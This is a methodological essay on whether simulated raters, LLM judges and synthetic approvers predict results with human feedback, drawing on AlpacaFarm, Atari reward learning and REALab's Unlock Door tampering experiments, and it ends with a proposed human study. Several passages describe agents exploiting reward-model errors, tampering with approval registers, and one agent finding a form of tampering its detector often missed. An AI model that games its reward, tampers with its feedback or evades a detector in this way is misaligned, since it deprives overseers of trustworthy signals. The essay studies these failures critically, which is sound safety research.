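A simulator used to choose between algorithms must rank them correctly. In the robot results of Yuan and colleagues, simulated feedback produced a strikingly wrong ranking. They tested three algorithms that learn from recorded data (IQL, CQL and TD3BC), each with two types of reward model. One was a simple network and the other a transformer, which can take earlier steps into account. Scores are averages over nine walking and running tasks, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance.

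| Algorithm and reward model | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple network | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| IQL, simple network | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, simple network | 50.9 | 50.1 |

The combination that ranked first with scripted labels ranked fifth with crowd labels. Someone choosing a reward model for TD3BC from the simulated results would have picked the simple network, which scored 20 points lower than the transformer with crowd labels. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is only about 0.37, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. The sample is small, with six combinations and three runs of each, and much of the drop came from a few tasks. In one walking task, TD3BC with the simple network fell from 86.0 to 26.3. But IQL's scores hardly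 changed, so the crowd labels cannot have been generally worse.

The outcome was much better for *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for training language models to follow instructions. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced crowd workers with prompted language models, mostly to save money. A thousand human comparisons cost them about $300, and a thousand simulated ones cost $6 to $12. They tested the whole procedure by training two models with each method. One learned from simulated preferences and was evaluated by simulated judges, and the other learned from human preferences and was evaluated by human judges. The score was how often judges preferred a model's answers to those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

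| Training method | Win rate, simulated throughout | Win rate, human throughout |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, reinforcement learning on a learned reward | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers, by learned reward | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration, which trains on such best answers | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Copying 52,000 example answers | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| Copying 10,000 example answers | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Further copying of the preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |

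The rankings in the two columns differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, and their rank correlation is 0.94. Dubois and colleagues emphasise a figure of 0.98, which also covers systems they did not train. The lower figure is the fairer test, because those additional systems range from GPT-4 to a model with no training in following instructions, and any reasonable judge would put most of them in the right order.

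The researchers could not have predicted this result from individual labels, because the simulated judges agreed with the majority of three people on 65% of pairs, and another person agreed with that majority on 66%.

The evidence covers simple one-turn requests, a single starting model (LLaMA 7B) and a small group of crowd workers. Human and simulated judges both preferred long answers, and training on either kind of feedback made answers longer, so part of the agreement between them may reflect this shared bias.

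### Why a more reliable annotator was a worse simulator

One carefully written GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as well as AlpacaFarm's whole pool of simulated judges did. Dubois and colleagues nevertheless made the simulated feedback less consistent by creating 13 annotators with different models and prompts and, for training, reversing 25% of the labels at random. If the pool agrees with people 65% of the time, reversing a quarter of its labels lowers agreement to roughly 57.5% (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25).

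The reason was *over-optimisation*. A reward model fitted to a limited number of labels contains errors, and an algorithm that optimises the model's score far enough begins to exploit them. With human feedback, win rates rose and then fell as the algorithms optimised further. AlpacaFarm's varied annotators reproduced the fall, but the single GPT-4 annotator did not. A researcher who relied on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that it was safe to optimise for much longer, and would have ranked choosing the best of 1,024 answers far above PPO, although people preferred PPO.

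Dubois and colleagues measured variability by how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the training annotators and 0.1 for GPT-4. Further tests showed some over-optimisation with random label reversals alone and the most with both the reversals and the 13 annotators. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, which leaves more errors to exploit.

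When people judged PPO models trained in different ways, the one trained on AlpacaFarm's noisy simulated feedback won 43% of the time, slightly less than the 44% its starting model achieved. The model trained on GPT-4's consistent feedback won 50%, and the one trained on human feedback won 55%. The simulator that best predicted which methods would work was therefore the worst of the three sources of training data. An accurate synthetic approver gives consistent feedback, which helps an agent learn but may hide failures that appear only with inconsistent raters.

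### Language models as judges and users since 2025

Researchers now commonly use language models in place of human raters. Some check individual labels against human judgments, and the results vary widely. *PanicToCalm* (2025), for example, describes a counselling agent for panic attacks trained on preferences from GPT-4o. It reports that the majority vote of three experts matched GPT-4o's preference on 88% of 50 pairs. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%. The experts agreed only moderately with one another, scoring 0.415 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth rater barely changed the score, which rose to 0.438.

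*Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) reports that human annotators agreed with more than 98% of the automatically generated labels in a sample of 200 scenarios from a dataset of dilemmas between conflicting values. The annotators saw each label next to the option it described and only had to accept or reject it, which makes agreement more likely than if they had labelled the options from scratch.

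The rate at which a simulated judge agrees with a person depends on the pairs being compared as well as on the judge. Suppose the two always agree on obvious pairs and agree half the time on close ones. They will agree on 90% of all pairs if 80% of the pairs are obvious, but on 60% if only 20% are obvious. The gap between 88% agreement for the counselling simulator and 65% for AlpacaFarm is therefore poor evidence that language models have become better judges.

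Human answers may also be an unreliable standard for judging simulated feedback. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often give answers without holding a real opinion, or make up a preference on the spot. Across two datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A simulator that matched the original majority on every prompt would therefore disagree with the majority of the remaining annotators on nearly a fifth of them.

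Simulated users usually answer more consistently than real people do. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 plays a person whose preferences a robot assistant has to learn. Its instructions list all of that person's preferences and forbid it to invent others. If the assistant asks about anything else, the simulated user replies that it doesn't mind. A real person without a preference might state one anyway, and the assistant would then learn a preference that nobody holds. The researchers also wrote a hostile version that contradicts the list, but deliberate contradiction is a different problem from a person whose sincere answer would change within an hour.

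*From Weights to Words* (2026) uses simulation in a more limited way, alongside an experiment with people. Each of its 50 synthetic participants has a known set of tastes and makes noisy choices according to the formula that the learning method assumes. Testing on them shows whether the method can recover preferences when its assumptions are true. If it succeeds there but does worse with people, the first explanation to consider is that those assumptions don't hold for people.

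Other researchers build the simulator from human data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) uses a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator scores two answers and chooses between them with the same formula as B-Pref's Stoc teacher, so it makes most of its mistakes when the scores are close. AlpacaFarm's random reversals of preferences are more like those of B-Pref's Mistake teacher.

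The researchers chose a simulator much larger than the 9-billion-parameter models they were training. They reason that people's choices may also be more complex than a language model can capture, so their results are more likely to carry over to people. This guards against a simulator that is unrealistically easy to learn from, but the simulator could still be complex in a different way from people. Only retraining on human feedback, as Dubois and colleagues did, can show whether it is.

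*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares human and synthetic preference data under a fixed budget, for helpfulness and for summarisation. The human data come from existing collections. For the synthetic data, one language model writes the answers and another, Qwen-3-32B, judges them. The two kinds of data can therefore differ in their answers as well as their raters, and either could cause a difference between the resulting models.

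### Comparisons that leave out tampering

Almost none of this work concerns tampering or decoupled approval. In the robot, Atari and Pac-Man experiments, the agent could not alter a label before it reached the learner. The raters also judged behaviour they could watch, whereas under decoupled approval they would often have to judge an action the agent did not take. The studies can show that human feedback sometimes reverses a ranking of algorithms, but they cannot show whether it would reverse the ranking of ordinary and decoupled approval.

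Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and trained new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents learned to exploit errors in the reward models, and their predicted reward kept rising while their game scores collapsed. When new labels kept arriving during training, the rater could mark down this behavior as soon as it appeared, and the researchers saw no lasting exploitation.

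"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" concludes that keeping a human in the loop effectively protects against agents exploiting loopholes in the learned reward in Atari games. But each frozen reward model came from the best of several runs, and the study had only one run per setting with human labels, so the evidence for this conclusion almost certainly comes from the synthetic rater. That rater compares clips by their true score, so it can always tell that a loophole scores badly. A person may not notice, especially if the agent appears to be making progress. In the same study, human annotators preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring, and the resulting reward functions trapped agents in repetitive behaviour that achieved nothing.

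## What a result with a synthetic approver supports

"Decoupled approval prevents tampering" is a natural summary of the Unlock Door experiments. For someone who plans to train an agent on human approval, it combines at least four claims, and each depends on the ones before it.

| Claim | Evidence from the synthetic approver |
|---|---|
| Decoupling reduces tampering in this environment if approval is accurate | Direct. With the same approver, tampering fell from 18% to 6% |
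| It still does so if approval is only roughly accurate | Slight. The network must have made some errors, but nobody measured or varied them |
| People can supply approval of that quality, even for actions the agent did not take | None |
| People can supply enough of it | None. Training took about 100 million steps |

Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval, so their experiments concern the first claim. Someone certain of that claim and 80% confident in each of the other three, given the ones before it, should be about 51% confident in all four. The conclusion would still cover only this environment.

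Decoupling makes the last claim harder to support, because corruption that cancels on average still adds noise. Suppose two actions differ in approval by 0.2, and the agent adds 20 to the observed rating on 5% of steps. The noise has a standard deviation of about 4.4, so the learner needs about 3,800 ratings of each action to reduce the standard error of the estimated difference to 0.1, half the true gap. A person giving one rating per second would need a little over two hours to compare these two actions. A network can share what it learns between similar states, so the total doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of states.

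### What passing and failing show

Kumar and colleagues call REALab a valid but incomplete unit test for tampering. A unit test is a small automatic check on one part of a program. They mean that an algorithm that avoids tampering in REALab may still tamper elsewhere, but that people should be very wary of deploying one that tampers there. This rests on their judgement, which they admit is subjective, that avoiding tampering is no harder in REALab than in the real world.

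An agent that passes a tampering test in a room with a few movable blocks may still tamper elsewhere. The room offers far fewer ways to tamper than an economy or a conversation. Its designer can put the registers out of the agent's reach, but a personal assistant has to interact with the person who rates it. An agent can also pass because it never discovers that the blocks move. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless another algorithm learned to tamper in the same room, as ordinary approval training did in Unlock Door.

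Kumar and colleagues say less about false alarms, where an algorithm fails in REALab but would be safe with people. The tampering-agnostic approver could cause one. In the two-action task, tampering adds 10 to a rating of 0, while the desired action gets a 1. Suppose a human supervisor notices tampering with probability q and then deducts P points. Ordinary training favours the desired action if

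10 − qP < 1, or qP > 9

To prevent tampering, a supervisor who deducts 20 points has to notice more than 45% of it, while a deduction of at most 5 points is too small even if they notice every instance. The same algorithm can therefore fail with a program that ignores tampering and succeed with a person who notices it and penalises it enough. The 1% tampering rate in Seek-Avoid, where the approver penalised tampering, is consistent with this. A person could also put the block back or end the session.

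The registers can also cause false alarms. The imitation agents did badly when demonstrations passed through the blocks, but Uesato and colleagues attribute most of the drop in performance to the design of the registers, so the result is weak evidence against imitation learning in general.

A failure with a tampering-agnostic approver still shows that the algorithm reinforces tampering whenever nobody objects, so its safety depends on the supervisor noticing the tampering and objecting to it. The agent trained against a tampering detector found a form of tampering that the detector often missed. A person who objects to an agent throwing blocks might also miss subtler tampering.

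Failing the test is stronger evidence that an algorithm is unsafe if safe algorithms rarely fail it. Suppose half of all candidate algorithms would be safe with human supervisors, and 40% of the unsafe ones pass the test.

| Share of safe algorithms that fail the test | Chance that an algorithm is safe if it passes | Chance that it is safe if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 14% |
| 30% | 64% | 33% |

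In the first row, a failure changes the initial 50% much more than a pass does, as Kumar and colleagues suggest. In the second row, the two are almost equally informative. Nobody has measured these rates for REALab, so it seems right to treat a failure there as a warning, but it would be too strong to say that a failure rules the algorithm out.

### Isolating incentives or removing the hard part

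Defenders of synthetic approvers can argue that removing human error isolates the algorithm's incentives. Critics can reply that such experiments leave out the hardest part of the problem, which is getting accurate approval from people.

The defenders are right about the comparison between ordinary and decoupled training, because both agents had the same adviser. But as the critics say, the comparison does not show whether people could advise the agent well enough.

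The critics are also right to question the comparison between the two methods, because human error may not affect both equally. For example, people might correctly judge 90% of the actions they watch but only 75% of the actions they have to imagine. Decoupling would then reduce tampering but also make the advice worse. An experiment with the network could not reveal this trade-off, because the network judges both kinds of action equally well.

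In interactive reinforcement learning, people advise an agent while it learns. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users*, sensibly recommend using simulated advisers during development and saving human trials until the agent is complete or stable. They regard simulated results as indicative and say that simulated users do not replace people.

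They also adopt three principles from research on spoken dialogue systems. A simulated user should do nothing the intended user would not do, be able to do everything that user might do, and vary instead of always acting like the average person. The approver in Unlock Door violates all three because it gives more precise ratings than any person could, never declines to answer, and never varies. It is therefore a poor model of a human supervisor, but it can still serve as a control in an experiment about incentives.

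Bignold and colleagues demonstrated their method on Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Their simulated adviser approved of accelerating in the direction the car was already moving. They varied how often the adviser was available and how often it was right, each from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points, and ran 100 experiments with each of the 36 combinations. A small amount of mostly accurate advice helped a great deal, and further advice helped less and less. Performance suffered badly once the advice was wrong more often than right.

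This result shows how much error one algorithm can tolerate in one task. It does not show whether human advisers would produce the same result, because the experiment had none. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that results with simulated advisers can differ from results with people. It also describes a way of using human feedback that worked for all kinds of users in a grid world but was ineffective in a version of the video game Mario, even with expert users. A test with people in one simple environment would therefore not show how well the algorithm works with people in other environments.

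### Why the scores are not forecasts

In Unlock Door, the decoupled policy-gradient agent earned a return of 13.7, which is 93% of the 14.8 earned by the agent that supplied the ratings. This measures how well the learner used a very large number of good ratings. Human trainers would give different ratings and far fewer of them, so there is no reason to expect the same 93%.

The same applies to sample efficiency, or how much an agent learns from a given amount of data. Uesato and colleagues warn that their efficiency comparisons may not hold in many practical settings. An algorithm that is ahead after 100 million ratings could be behind after 10,000, especially if it learns from noisier ratings.

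A synthetic result can overestimate or underestimate how well an agent would do with human feedback. In some of the Atari and Pac-Man experiments, human feedback produced better agents than a program's feedback did, so subtracting a fixed allowance for human imperfection from a synthetic score would not predict the result with people.

Recent studies of simulated customers show that such scores can be misleading. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a benchmark in which a customer-service agent must complete a user's requests. With GPT-4o as the agent throughout, the success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which language model played the customer.

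They then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, that the agent had achieved with a simulated customer. Its average simulated success rate was therefore 50%, close to the 45.2% it achieved with people in the United States. But with people, it succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on those where its simulated success rate was 60%. The averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

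Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected those tasks. They ran each task only five times in simulation, and a task with a true success rate of 30% has a 17% chance of failing all five times. Fresh simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 tasks from the same benchmark. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of the necessary information at the start, and pushed back less when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so the agent succeeded more often than it did with people. More capable language models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically.

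The choice of simulator can matter even more in other tasks. In a simulated kitchen, *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) kept the assistant fixed and changed only the model that played the user. The share of tasks completed on time ranged from 2.2% to 28.9%. Either figure can be reported as the assistant's success rate only if the simulated user is named too.

Simulators that hold conversations can differ from people in more ways than an approver that only returns numbers. But the approver has the same basic problem, because the agent's score depends on the approver as well as the learner. *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) makes a similar point about offline tests of interactive systems, which researchers commonly use to compare systems but which are poor at measuring how useful a system is. Comparisons are safer than forecasts, although switching from scripted to human labels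 has sometimes reversed the result of a comparison.

### A follow-up in stages

A full repeat of Unlock Door with human ratings would be too expensive, but researchers could test the missing claims in a cheaper order.

Researchers could begin by measuring how often people agree with the approver. Each participant would see what the agent sees and choose the better of two possible actions, without learning which one the agent took. The situations should come from the training of both ordinary and decoupled agents and include moments when the agent could move a register. About 250 independent answers would estimate an agreement rate near 80% to within 5 percentage points. Answers from the same person are not fully independent, so the study needs many participants as well as many questions.

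The researchers should report agreement between people and the network separately for small and large gaps in approval, because disagreements about actions of nearly equal value do little harm. Repeating some questions would help distinguish inconsistent answers from stable biases. The network may be wrong when it disagrees with a person, so the researchers could run the simulation forward many times from each action to see which leads to more reward.

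The measure of agreement needs testing too. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users, including changed goals and a bias towards one agent. Three existing sets of measures each detected only five or six of the faults. All three missed the bias, although it changed how the agents ranked. The paper's new measures detected all ten faults, but the researchers designed them in response to these gaps, so the measures may do worse on other faults. In the approval study, researchers could create a simulated rater that slightly overrates the decoupled agent's usual actions, and check whether their measure of agreement detects the bias.

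The next stage would replay people's measured errors in simulation. Bignold and colleagues suggest building simulated users from the results of human trials or creating a range of them with different levels of accuracy. Both would make sense here. Each simulated rater should copy one participant, since averaging participants could hide opposite biases. If a participant always misjudges a certain movement, the simulated rater should do the same instead of drawing a new random error each time. Researchers could then compare ordinary and decoupled training with each simulated rater and with errors somewhat larger than those they measured.

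If decoupling loses its advantage with realistic errors, the researchers should improve the way they collect approval before paying for a live study. If it doesn't, they still need the live study, because replayed errors cannot show how people react to an agent that changes during training. The agent may also reach situations where nobody measured human error.

The live study should use a smaller task, and perhaps larger actions, such as "go to the sensor" instead of individual movements. People would train some agents with ordinary approval and others with decoupled approval. The original program would train further agents with the same number of ratings, so that the amount of feedback could not explain any difference between the results with people and with the program. For decoupled training, the person should give each rating before seeing what the agent did.

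### How many agents and how many people

Suppose the live study aims to detect the same difference as in Unlock Door, 18% against 6%. It uses the usual 5% significance level and should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). With p₁ = 0.18, p₂ = 0.06 and an average p̄ = 0.12, the standard formula for the number of episodes per method is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

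which gives about 114.

This calculation assumes that the episodes are independent evidence about the method, but 114 episodes from one trained agent are mainly evidence about that agent. Training another agent with the same method may produce a different policy, and running more episodes with the original agent cannot show how different.

Suppose the true tampering rates of agents trained by the same method have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If an experimenter trains one agent with each of two equally good methods, the two agents' rates will differ by at least 12 points about 40% of the time, even with unlimited test episodes.

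If s is the standard deviation between training runs and each agent plays m test episodes, the variance of one agent's measured tampering rate is roughly

s² + 0.102/m

where 0.102 is the average of p(1 − p) for the two methods. Additional episodes reduce only the second term. With 100 test episodes per agent, the study needs approximately the following number of independently trained agents.

| Standard deviation between training runs | Agents per method |
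|---|---|
| 3 percentage points | 4 |
| 6 percentage points | 7 |
| 10 percentage points | 13 |
| 15 percentage points | 27 |

Uesato and colleagues report little variation between seeds, so the first row may be about right for a synthetic approver, though two seeds per method are too few to be sure. Human trainers would probably add more variation because they differ in skill and habits.

A human study needs enough trainers as well as enough agents, because ten agents trained by one person all reflect that person's way of teaching. With a standard deviation of 10 points and a different trainer for every agent, the study would need about 26 people across the two methods.

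The study could need fewer people if each person trained one agent with each method. If the two agents' tampering rates had a correlation of 0.5, about nine people would be enough. The order of the methods should be random, because people may get better at teaching or lose interest by the second session. Researchers could run a pilot study to estimate the real variation and correlation before deciding how many people to recruit.

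### What to report about the approver

To judge how far a synthetic result generalizes, readers need to know how the approver works and what the experimenters varied. The table below lists the most useful details and gives them for Unlock Door.

| Detail to report | Unlock Door |
|---|---|
| Source of the ratings and the future they assume | A network trained on secure rewards, with ratings that approximate Q* |
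| What the approver observes, and whether the agent can alter it | The agent's own view, which the approver receives directly |
| Whether ratings penalise the behaviour under test | No deliberate penalty for tampering |
| Results with a baseline algorithm and the same approver | Ordinary approval training, with both learning algorithms |
| Performance of the agent that supplied the ratings | Return of 14.8, with tampering in 6% of episodes |
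| Size and pattern of errors in the ratings | No figures |
| Human traits left out | A discussion of cost and of judging untaken actions, but no tests |
| Results after different numbers of ratings | Figures for the end of training only |
| Number of independently trained agents | Two per approval method |
| Number of independently trained approvers | Apparently one |
| Adjustments that affect how easily agents misbehave | Distance between registers and apples, tuned by hand in several REALab experiments |

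Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Experimenters could save and test each agent after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 ratings to see whether decoupling helps with a number of ratings that people could supply. They could also train a second approver from a different random starting point and repeat the comparison. Seshadri and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers who use simulated customers report results with several user models. If the difference between ordinary and decoupled training changed substantially with the second approver, running more test episodes with the original approver would not make the result more general.
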